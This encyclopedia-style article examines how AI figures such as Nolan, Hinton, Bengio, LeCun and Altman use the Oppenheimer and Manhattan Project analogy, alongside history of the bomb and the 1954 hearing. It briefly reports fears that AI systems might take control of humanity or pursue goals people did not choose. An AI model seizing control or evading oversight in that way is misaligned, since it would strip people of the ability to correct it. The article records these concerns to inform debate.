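# The Oppenheimer analogy in AI researchers' public view of themselves since 2023

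## The atomic scientists, the 2023 film and the phrase "Oppenheimer moment"

The Oppenheimer analogy compares the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) to J. Robert Oppenheimer and the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer (1904–1967), an American theoretical physicist, directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the first bombs. The comparison is older than Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* of July 2023, but the film gave it a mass audience and a catchphrase, "Oppenheimer moment", which means a time when the makers of a technology must face its consequences. Some speakers use it to urge restraint and others to argue for building faster, and they often have different years of Oppenheimer's life in mind.

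### From fission to the security hearing

In late 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. In January 1939 Lise Meitner, a colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission, as Nagamiya (2026) recounts in *The Atomic Bomb*. Each split releases nearly a hundred million times as much energy as burning one molecule of paper, along with two or three neutrons that can split further nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter, dated 2 August 1939, warning President Franklin D. Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

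Washington responded with a committee and $6,000. The push to build a bomb came from Britain, where Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in March 1940 that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would make a bomb that an aircraft could carry. The Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the bombs, began in August 1942 under Roosevelt, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. Van Dongen's *Black holes were born* (2023) dates Oppenheimer's appointment as scientific director to October. On 2 December Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

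The Los Alamos scientists exploded their first device in the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert, on 16 July 1945. Some of them had earlier considered whether such a blast might ignite the atmosphere. Germany had surrendered in May. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and the two bombs killed as many as 200,000 people. Some of the project's scientists had openly opposed using the weapon on Japan.

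After the war, Oppenheimer helped draft a plan to put atomic energy under the control of an international body rather than individual countries. The United States presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, but the plan was dead by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Oppenheimer and other government advisers then opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses nuclear fusion, but President Harry Truman ordered work on it to go ahead in January 1950.

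In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy. President Dwight Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Oppenheimer contested the suspension, but after 19 days of hearings a board of the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore his security clearance, and the commission upheld the refusal in June 1954. At the hearings he gave the testimony about "technically sweet" work that AI researchers now quote. Mecklin (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, argues that Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb decided the case, rather than any disloyalty. Other accounts give more weight to his friendships with communists before the war.

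Oppenheimer died in 1967 without regaining his security clearance. On 16 December 2022, seven months before Nolan's film opened, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision to revoke it. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement* (2022), she blamed "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" and said later evidence had confirmed his loyalty.

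### Nolan and the unnamed researchers

Nolan adapted *Oppenheimer* from *American Prometheus*, the biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin. The film earned nearly $1 billion in cinemas and won seven Academy Awards, according to a Bulletin commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, *'Oppenheimer' Moment and governing advances in science* (2024). It reached so many people partly because it centres on one man. Charles Thorpe wrote in Fortune (2023) that Oppenheimer's life offers "a human-scaled way to talk about an otherwise overwhelming topic". This also appeals to people who want to talk about AI, but focusing on one man leaves out some of the history. Nagamiya, a physicist who saw the film in Japan, noticed that it largely left out the bomb research that came before Oppenheimer joined. Viewers who know the history only from the film therefore miss most of the years before governments decided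 to build a bomb, when Szilard and others were still arguing about whether one was possible and whom to tell.

Nolan tied the film to AI in mid-July 2023, a few days before its release, on a panel with Bird after a preview screening in New York. Chuck Todd, then host of NBC's political programme *Meet the Press*, moderated and asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer. Nolan said he hoped so. Geraghty reports in *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* that he then described his talks with "the leading researchers in the field of AI", who "literally refer to this" as their Oppenheimer moment. He said they were looking to history to learn what scientists owe the world when their inventions "may have unintended consequences". In the version Quartz printed, the researchers also wanted guidance on how science, technology, government and society ought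 to deal with one another.

Nolan named none of these researchers. In August he repeated the claim on the radio programme *Fresh Air*, in an interview that WNYC published as *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world*. This time he referred to "a lot of the researchers in AI" rather than "leading researchers", and again named no one. The best-known account of how AI researchers see themselves is therefore a film director's summary of private conversations, which he gave while promoting a film. It is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible, since Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had paraphrased Oppenheimer to the New York Times earlier that year. Nolan did not say how many researchers he meant, whether they ran companies or worked for them, or which of Oppenheimer's decisions they saw as their own.

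The word "unintended" also fits the history less well than it first appears, since nobody at Los Alamos could have called the destruction of a city an unintended consequence of the bomb. *The world reckons with a new 'Oppenheimer moment'*, a Washington Post columnist's analysis reprinted in News India Times, recalled that Oppenheimer helped prepare the mission against Japan and regretted that the weapon had come too late for use against Nazi Germany. The word better describes the nuclear arms race, if it applies at all, because he and his colleagues tried to prevent one after the war.

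Nolan's argument at the panel was about accountability, and it was narrower than the phrase he made famous. He complained that companies had talked about algorithms for 15 years while refusing to answer for what the algorithms did. He found the same habit terrifying with AI, above all because he expected AI systems to enter defence infrastructure and end up in charge of nuclear weapons. If people could treat such a system as separate from the people who program and use it, he said, "then we're doomed". Hollywood's actors had just joined its writers on strike, partly over the use of AI, and Nolan told the audience that the labour dispute and the wider argument about AI both came from a failure to keep innovators accountable.

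Nolan had made this argument in June, before the panel, in an interview with WIRED. Thiessen, in *Christopher Nolan Reveals His Thoughts On The Dangers Of AI*, reports that Nolan saw the greatest danger in an "abdication of responsibility". He argued that companies already used algorithms to escape blame, and that anyone who accepts that AI is all-powerful also accepts that it can relieve people of responsibility. Okazawa (2023), in *Christopher Nolan "Optimistic" About the Future of AI in Filmmaking*, reports that in the same interview Nolan criticised journalists, who in his view ignored the subject until a chatbot could write for a local newspaper. His position fits awkwardly with the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", which he popularised. Speakers now use it mostly to stress how powerful AI is, and Nolan regarded such talk as a possible excuse for avoiding responsibility.

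Nolan's interview with the Bulletin, the most detailed of that summer, is about the bomb and does not mention AI. Mecklin met him in May and published the conversation on 17 July. Nolan was drawn to Oppenheimer by the Trinity test, which scientists carried out even though they could not completely rule out that it would end all life. He called that a responsibility nobody in history had faced before. He was also drawn to the idea that knowledge cannot be taken back once it is released. Asked whether the work had changed his mind about nuclear weapons, Nolan said that the more he read, the more they had seemed like ordinary armaments, until he saw that this familiarity was the real danger. He spoke throughout of nuclear weapons as a unique threat, which suggests that he never meant to equate them with AI, though it doesn't rule out a comparison.

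Nolan told Mecklin that Oppenheimer was "the ultimate Rorschach test", after the inkblots in which psychologists' patients see whatever is on their minds, and he distrusted anyone who drew simple answers from the story. At the New York panel, Todd asked him whether Silicon Valley's leaders understood what AI implied. "They say that they do", Nolan answered, and he thought that at least helped. Weiss's *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"* quotes him as offering a cautionary tale with no easy answers. Bird had a more definite hope, that the film would start a conversation about scientists as public intellectuals who advise a society full of technology it does not understand well.

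### The phrase before and after the film

Quartz traces the phrase, as applied to AI, to Alan Cooper, a software designer known as the "father of Visual Basic", who gave a conference keynote called *The Oppenheimer Moment* in February 2018. First uses are hard to prove, and the organisers' announcement describes a talk about how to keep technology products in general from being evil. Cooper defined the moment as when designers realise that others have turned their good intentions to bad ends, or that an algorithm is racist although its makers are not. Because this definition involves surprise, it fits a designer of social media better than it fits Oppenheimer, who knew that he was making a bomb.

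Researchers who study how to govern AI had turned to the same history even earlier, usually to learn about secrecy, treaties and timing. The popular Oppenheimer analogy is more about people, particularly their consciences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. One of them, written by Katja Grace in 2015, examines Szilard's attempts to persuade physicists to keep fission research secret. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the plans of the 1940s to put atomic energy under a world authority. In 2022, Toby Ord used the Manhattan Project to examine how long a laboratory can keep its ideas from rivals. He concluded that even Los Alamos-level security would leave competitors close behind, so safety research could not wait until the last moment.

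Hatz also noticed that the early studies focused on the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control it, while more recent ones often discuss later institutions, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the arms control treaties of the Cold War. Hatz suggests that progress in AI explains the shift. If so, the film drew public attention back to 1945 while many specialists were turning to the decades that followed.

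Publicity for the film began in 2022, and Quartz reports that several technology experts used the phrase from then on. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used it in June 2023 to warn of an alien intelligence that could become more powerful than humans. The trailers may have influenced uses from those months, but they clearly did not influence Cooper's keynote or the academic work.

In less than a month after the July panel, the phrase went from a remark about scientists' private worries to a label for executives and an argument for legislation. Within days of the film's release, Alexander Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, published an essay in the New York Times that likened the choice over AI to the one the atomic scientists had faced. The Washington Post columnist called Hinton and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "this generation's Oppenheimers", a label neither man had asked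 for, and credited the comparison to Nolan. The same column reported that Senator Edward Markey had proposed a law to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Bird endorsed the proposal, arguing that humanity had missed its chance to stop a nuclear arms race at the start and should not miss the next one.

The phrase has remained in use, and the Bulletin's writers and the venture capital firm a16z, who agree on very little about weapons, have both found it useful. The Bulletin commentary of March 2024 used the Academy Awards to warn of a "frenzy" around new technologies, including AI. In 2026 a16z, which invests in AI, put the phrase at the head of an essay on the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. The essay argued that nobody should treat the next kind of superweapon as an ordinary matter of private property. TechRadar has since run Nolan's sentence about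 the researchers as a quote of the day, with a short list of parallels and their flaws.

### Five claims inside one comparison

A speaker who invokes Oppenheimer may be making any of five claims: that the stakes are as large as those of the atomic bomb, that the makers foresaw the danger, that the makers are responsible, that the technology was inevitable, or that someone must now control it. Speakers seldom say which they mean, although the claims need different evidence and a person can accept some while rejecting others.

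The most common reason for comparing AI to the atomic bomb is that the stakes are as large, and Hatz found that authors often justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does so by classing AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies that can serve peaceful ends or cause catastrophe. After August 1945 nobody had to be persuaded that the atomic bomb could destroy a city. Claims that AI could do at least that much damage still rest largely on forecasts, and Hatz lists the lack of a consensus like the one after Hiroshima among the main differences between the two cases. In this respect, AI's situation is closer to that of 1939 than 1945, because scientists then also had to argue from what a technology might do.

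Even with the bomb, some physicists foresaw the danger and others did not. Hendrycks and colleagues retell a well-known story in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and Szilard read the remark and conceived the chain reaction the next day. By Nolan's account to Mecklin, when news of fission reached Berkeley, Oppenheimer and two colleagues apparently went to a blackboard and proved that it could not happen. But by the time he took charge of Los Alamos, he knew exactly what the laboratory was for. Cooper's version of the Oppenheimer moment leaves out this foresight, which changes the moral, because designers who could not have known what others would do with their product deserve less blame than people who knew and continued.

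Nolan was interested in the claim that the makers are responsible. Its weak point is the word "makers". Oppenheimer neither discovered fission nor owned the bomb. He ran a laboratory under an army general, and a president decided how to use the bomb. When Oppenheimer later told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman complained to his aides about a "crybaby scientist". Private companies lead the development of AI, as Hatz stresses, and their chief executives choose what to build and whom to sell it to. An executive who claims Oppenheimer's burden is therefore accepting rather little responsibility, since Oppenheimer had less say than the executive does. The comparison fits a researcher employed by such a company better.

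It is hard to hold people responsible for something that would have happened without them. Nolan leaned toward this view of the bomb as inevitable when he spoke of knowledge that nobody can take back. The history partly supports it. Physicists in several countries grasped the meaning of fission within weeks, and no one could have kept it hidden for long. But building a weapon required more than that knowledge. Van Dongen describes the Americans as slumbering until the British woke them, and Britain, which had the crucial calculation first, lacked the money and the safety from bombing to build large enrichment plants. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US economic output. Some country would probably have built a bomb eventually, but one existed in the summer of 1945 because of choices people made. Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable may likewise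 be right that it will be built but wrong about when, and the argument is often about the timing.

The claim that someone must now control the technology does not specify who. Markey wanted Congress to rule out one use. The planners of 1946 wanted a world authority with a monopoly over the dangerous work, and OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for AI in 2023. The a16z essay questions whether a private company should have the last word. Critics of nuclear models for AI point out that inspectors can count uranium far more easily than software, and that AI develops faster than treaties do. Hatz accepts these objections but still defends the comparison, because a precedent can be useful without being a template. The 1946 plan failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance, and a similar plan for AI could fail for the same reason. Still, governments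 once seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful weapon, and Hatz argues that this makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

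## Geoffrey Hinton's regret and the phrase "technically sweet"

Geoffrey Hinton applied Oppenheimer's words to himself well before Nolan's film made the comparison popular. Hinton is a British-born computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In 1972, as a graduate student, he began working on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data. Few researchers believed in them at the time. In 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Google paid $44 million for the company the three had started. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had resigned from Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

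### The 2023 interview

Metz (2023) reported in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that part of Hinton now regretted his life's work. The wording is Metz's, and later writers have tended to drop the "part". Lichtenberg (2026), for example, says in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton left Google "saying he regretted his life's work". In his own words, Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". When people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." Metz added that he no longer says this.

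The rest of the interview suggests why. Hinton had assumed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. He stopped believing that in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained much larger systems, and he now thought companies should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it. Several researchers have since left AI companies with public warnings, but Hinton did not leave in protest against Google. On the day the article appeared, he wrote that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted very responsibly.

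Hinton also thought the nuclear comparison had a limit, because with AI, unlike nuclear weapons, he saw no way of knowing whether a company or country was working on it in secret. He used Oppenheimer's explanation of why scientists build dangerous things, but he did not think the bomb offered much guidance on how to control them.

Hinton had used the word "sweet" about his research years earlier. In a 2015 New Yorker article, Raffi Khatchadourian reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he did the research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

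### What Oppenheimer admitted in 1954

Oppenheimer used the phrase on 13 April 1954, near the start of his security hearing, while his own lawyer was questioning him about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he had chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, when it recommended against a crash programme to build the bomb. The statement he signed made the moral argument that by holding back, the United States could set an example and put some limit on total war. But the design available at the time was also bad. Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), an edited transcript of the hearing, includes an October 1949 letter from Oppenheimer to James Conant, the president of Harvard, in which he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart".

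The design changed in 1951. Gordon Dean, then the commission's chairman, told the hearing that calculations by Stanislaw Ulam at Los Alamos had suggested that the 1949 version was either impossible or would mean giving up far too many atomic bombs. In June Dean gathered everyone who might contribute for a two-day meeting in Princeton, with Oppenheimer presiding. Edward Teller presented an entirely new approach, which historians generally credit to Ulam as well. Dean recalled that everyone left enthusiastic and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Within four days Dean had committed the commission to a new plant it had no money budgeted for. The United States exploded the device in November 1952.

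This experience lay behind Oppenheimer's sentence, of which Hinton quoted only half. Oppenheimer went on to say that "you argue about what to do about it" only once you have had your technical success. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb, and he could not well imagine the 1949 report taking the same tone if the committee had known what it learned by early 1951. A little later he added that, with that knowledge, the committee should have recommended going ahead "full steam". He also believed that its later reports on the subject did not mention the moral and political issues.

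Three days later Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, asked whether Oppenheimer's concern had grown as the weapon became more practicable. Oppenheimer answered that the opposite was true of his concern about development. He said the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so people could still argue against wanting the weapon even if they could have it. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb once it existed.

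Hinton's shortened version answers the question of why a scientist does dangerous work. The full passage is more uncomfortable, because in it Oppenheimer admitted that he would probably have dropped a moral objection he had signed if the design had been better. He did not apologise for this, and he had a reason to stress it. His accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so it helped him to show that his opposition had depended on the state of the design. He was probably not inventing this for the board, though, because he had already written in the 1949 letter to Conant that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon".

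The "technically sweet" remark only partly explains Los Alamos. John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, testified that he and his colleagues thought the Germans were far ahead and expected whichever nation got the bomb first to win the war. Many of the atomic scientists started from that fear. Hinton had no such reason for his work, and curiosity explains more of it than it does of theirs.

### What the two men regretted

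At the hearing, Roger Robb, the lawyer who questioned witnesses for the board, asked Oppenheimer whether he had moral scruples about the casualties at Hiroshima. "Terrible ones", he said. Robb pressed him on whether he had therefore argued against dropping the bomb. Oppenheimer had not, though he had given the secretary of war the scientists' arguments on both sides, without endorsing the case against. He had also helped to choose the target. "I did my job", he told Robb, adding that he would have made the bombs in a different shape if someone had asked and it had been feasible. He said more plainly that the world would be somewhat safer if both sides could have avoided the hydrogen bomb.

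Oppenheimer was troubled by the dead and by the arms race, but he never disowned the work itself. He said in a 1947 lecture that physicists had "known sin", yet in Tokyo in 1960 he told reporters that he did not regret having had something to do with the bomb's technical success. Lichtenberg's description of him as a man who built something world-changing and came to regret it matches how most people remember him, but it is only partly right.

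Hinton is in a similar position. On 8 October 2024, the day the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced that he and the physicist John Hopfield would share the Nobel Prize in Physics, a journalist on the press call asked whether he had regrets. According to Firstpost's *'AI will eventually take control'* (2024), he distinguished two kinds of regret, guilt about "doing something you shouldn't have done" and regret about something you would do again in the same circumstances, although it may not end well. He had the second kind. He would make the same choices, but he worried that systems more intelligent than people would eventually take control.

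In Stockholm that December, Hinton repeated that he felt no guilty regret, but said he wished he had "thought about safety earlier" (CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, 2024). In the official Nobel interview, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he explained that he had always thought superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, was a long way off and a problem for later. He noted that Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them. Hinton said that most people, himself included, ignore such a problem until it is close.

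A year later, Hinton defined guilt more narrowly. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) reports a conversation in which he told the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao that guilty regret requires knowing at the time that what you are doing is wrong. He said he did not feel guilty because he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks".

Hinton's defence that he did not foresee the danger is hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks. He had a stock reply for people who asked about the dangers, and in 2015 he told Bostrom that he expected political abuse. The defence fits these remarks if the risk he overlooked was that machines might take over, which he had thought was decades away. In that case the defence, which Oppenheimer could not have offered, covers the risk of takeover but does little to excuse the misuse Hinton did foresee.

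In 2026 Hinton has sounded gloomier about the outcome without accepting more blame for it. When an interviewer at a conference in New York in May asked how he compared with Oppenheimer, he answered, "Oppenheimer never got the Nobel Prize in physics." By November he was saying that humanity might have been better off never developing AI. Booth (2026) reported this remark in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, along with Hinton's warning of a major incident by the end of 2027, perhaps one that briefly knocked out the electricity supply or the banks. According to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, he thinks there is still time, though it may take a serious incident before governments regulate AI properly.

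In an October podcast interview, summarised by the Chinese site Huxiu in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton said that work on AI would not and should not stop, because it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education. According to the summary, he wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must, and thinks governments may have only a year or two to set this up. This would partly reverse the order Oppenheimer described in 1954. Researchers could still pursue whatever they found technically sweet, but the argument about what to do with it would have to come before the public got it. Such a rule would do less about a system that is dangerous inside the laboratory, and Hinton also joined 400 scientists that month in calling for a global body to contain AI, as *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

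### "Somebody else would have"

Hinton's normal excuse is that others would have done the work without him. In his conversation with Zhao, he said science would have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein, but without him things "might have been delayed a week or two". He thought it was nearly always nonsense to credit one person with a scientific development.

Some of Hinton's own recollections suggest a longer delay. In the Nobel interview he remembered that almost everyone in computer science had dismissed neural networks, that AI journals had in effect refused to publish papers on them, and that working in the field took the confidence to think everybody else was wrong. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed him in 1983, remembers an obscure scientist with an approach outside the mainstream (Wright, 2026, *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*). Losing even one researcher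 would have set back such a small field considerably. But Hinton had collaborators. He developed the Boltzmann machine, an early network that learns from examples, with Terry Sejnowski, and says that neither would have had the theory without the other. Someone would very probably have made neural networks work eventually. "A week or two" still looks too short an estimate of the delay, though nobody can measure the true figure.

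The length of the delay matters because Hinton regrets the timing. AI is "coming faster than we expected", he told Zhao, and people may not have enough time to work out how to coexist with it. If the speed is the harm, his excuse that somebody else would have built the technology holds only if they would have built it just as soon.

Oppenheimer considered the same question at his hearing. If the United States had done nothing about the atom during the war, he said, nobody could guarantee that the Russians would never have had a bomb, but he believed they would not have had one nearly so soon. American success, the resulting publicity and prestige, and espionage had all made the bomb a higher priority for them. The excuse assumes that rivals would have done the same work on the same schedule anyway, but seeing somebody succeed can make them start sooner or work faster. Public demonstrations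 of AI may have the same effect. Hinton himself said in 2023 that Google had been careful about what it released until Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine. *In any light*, Galison and Bernstein's study of the hydrogen bomb decision, opens with a remark conceding that scientists could not prevent the weapon if it was possible and could only "retard its completion by some years", though a delay of that length is useful to someone who wants time to prepare.

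Any one of the researchers who developed neural networks could say that the field would have managed without them, and most would be right. But it would not have managed if none of them had done the work, so the excuse can reduce the difference that one person made, but not the difference the group made together.

Even if the prediction is correct, it does not settle whether a person should have done the work. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated this problem in 1973 with George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a keener man will take the job and push the research harder. Judged by results alone, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked people's particular responsibility for what they themselves do, which differs from their responsibility for what others do if they refuse.

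Hinton once acted on that view. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then funded most American AI research. The Pentagon had plenty of other researchers to pay, so his refusal cannot have made much difference to it. The argument that "somebody else would have" done the work applied there at least as well as it did to neural networks. He evidently does not believe, then, that work is acceptable just because someone else would do it. His better defence is the one he gave Zhao, that he thought AI would do good.

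### Bengio and LeCun

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had also worked on neural networks when the field was unpopular. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how quickly AI would advance. Because of ChatGPT, he came to believe that human-level AI might be years away rather than decades, and he has said he worries about his grandson's future.

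Bengio responded by changing what he works on. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. He thinks the greatest danger comes from capable systems that act on goals people did not choose, so he wants a system without goals that could check those that have them. Hinton has mostly used his fame instead. On the day of the Nobel announcement, he told Adam Smith of the prize's website, in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), that he hoped the award would make him more credible. He also still enjoys research. Huxiu reports that he recently used GPT to test a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm, and it did a week's worth of experiments in minutes.

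LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to found a company, thinks there is little to regret. He rejects the comparison with the atomic bomb because the bomb's makers designed it to destroy cities, while AI is meant to make people more capable. In June 2023 he compared AI to the turbojet instead. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, he said, because nobody had invented one, but engineers later made jets extremely reliable. He expected the same of human-level AI. By Wright's account, he has also argued that researchers understand their models well enough to rule out large, dark surprises.

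Wright disputes that last point by listing abilities that nobody deliberately built in. On classic tests of whether someone can work out what another person is thinking, GPT-3 answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. Such unexpected abilities weaken a reassurance that depends on researchers knowing what they have made, though they are not a loss of control. The turbojet analogy also has a gap. Engineers learned to make jets safe partly by studying crashes that each killed a limited number of people, whereas Hinton fears a failure that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

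LeCun's objection about purpose is stronger against the Oppenheimer comparison than against one Hinton has used more recently. In November 2026, Hinton warned of an AI "Chernobyl" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, was built to generate electricity, and its operators believed they understood it.

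## Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and the choice of a nuclear-age model for an AI laboratory

Sam Altman compared his plans to the Manhattan Project before OpenAI existed, and he did so with ambition rather than Hinton's regret. In May 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", so he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes the message, in which Altman also suggested hiring many of the field's top 50 or so people, paying them as a start-up would, and giving the technology to the world through a non-profit.

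Altman was making two of the five claims, that AI is inevitable and that the right people should therefore control it. The rival in his plan was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded and Google bought in 2014, roughly as Germany had been the rival for the atomic scientists. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", and added that he and his colleagues shared the concern. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) The email is in The Tech Emails Files, a collection that includes messages from Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

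Altman compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project at a 2019 dinner with Cade Metz of the New York Times, who published the remark in March 2023, a month before he reported Hinton's resignation. Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research* reports that Altman called the bomb effort a project on the scale of OpenAI, "the level of ambition we aspire to". He also mentioned that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, 22 April. Ambition is not one of the five claims, though it comes closest to the one about stakes. Altman then made the claim of inevitability on Oppenheimer's authority, paraphrasing him as saying that "Technology happens because it is possible."

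### What Oppenheimer told Los Alamos in November 1945

Oppenheimer said something similar about discovery. The historian Richard Rhodes quotes him as saying that scientists find the deep things in science because it was possible to find them, not because they are useful. But discovering something is different from building it. Oppenheimer gave his fullest early account of why he and his colleagues built the bomb in a speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director. The laboratory republished the speech in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*.

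Oppenheimer began with the motives people had given for joining. They had feared that the enemy would get the bomb first, although that fear faded once it was clear the Allies would win. Some joined out of curiosity or a sense of adventure. Others argued that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it, or that the bomb was less likely to lead to disaster if the United States developed it than if anyone else did. Oppenheimer believed all of these reasons and thought he had given them all himself at some point. But he said the real reason was "an organic necessity", because a scientist cannot hold back from such work.

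The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, introducing excerpts from the speech in *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, takes this to mean that he justified the bomb as inevitable instead of apologising for it. That is a fair reading, but Oppenheimer said the scientists could not stop because they believed it is good to find out how the world works and to hand mankind "the greatest possible power to control the world". Altman's version leaves the scientists out, so that technology simply happens. This matters because if the cause is a set of beliefs, people can examine those beliefs and act differently. Oppenheimer did not draw that conclusion. He thought that anyone who gave up the beliefs would stop being a scientist.

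He also said that a scientist must believe knowledge is valuable in itself, share it with anyone who is interested, and be "willing to take the consequences". He opposed secrecy for this reason, and thought the complaint that it made work inconvenient was shallow. But he didn't tell his audience to publish the design of the bomb. He argued that how much to keep secret was an international question, which the United States should not settle alone or just with Britain.

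Most of the rest of the speech is about what the scientists now owed other people. Oppenheimer offered four points as a possible start:

- Everyone should recognise the arrangement as temporary and reconsider it within a year or two.
- A joint atomic energy commission should have the sole power to develop peaceful uses, free from review by heads of state.
- Nations should more or less force the exchange of scientists and students.
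- Nobody should make any bombs.

Oppenheimer called such cooperation a "pilot plant" for ending war altogether, but he doubted that his own proposals would solve the problem. He asked scientists who advise governments to separate what they know to be true from what they hope may be true. Near the end he reminded them that "we are not only scientists; we are men, too", and that the value of science depends on the world of other people.

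When Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer's speech over dessert, he kept the sentence that excuses the builders and left out the demands Oppenheimer placed on them. He had no obligation to summarise the speech, and a paraphrase in conversation could not have covered all of it. Some of the demands he left out appeared four years later in OpenAI's own proposals.

### From an atomic agency to a uranium rod

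In the spring of 2023 Altman spoke mostly about control. When an ABC interviewer asked who should put guardrails on ChatGPT, he said society should. The New Atlantis quotes him imagining representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions who would write down what the system may do. On 22 May he, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a more definite plan. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) cites nuclear energy as a common example of a technology too risky to manage only by reacting to problems. It says superintelligence efforts will probably need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency).

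The new agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, restrict how widely companies deploy them and require audits. Companies would begin by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The three founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year.

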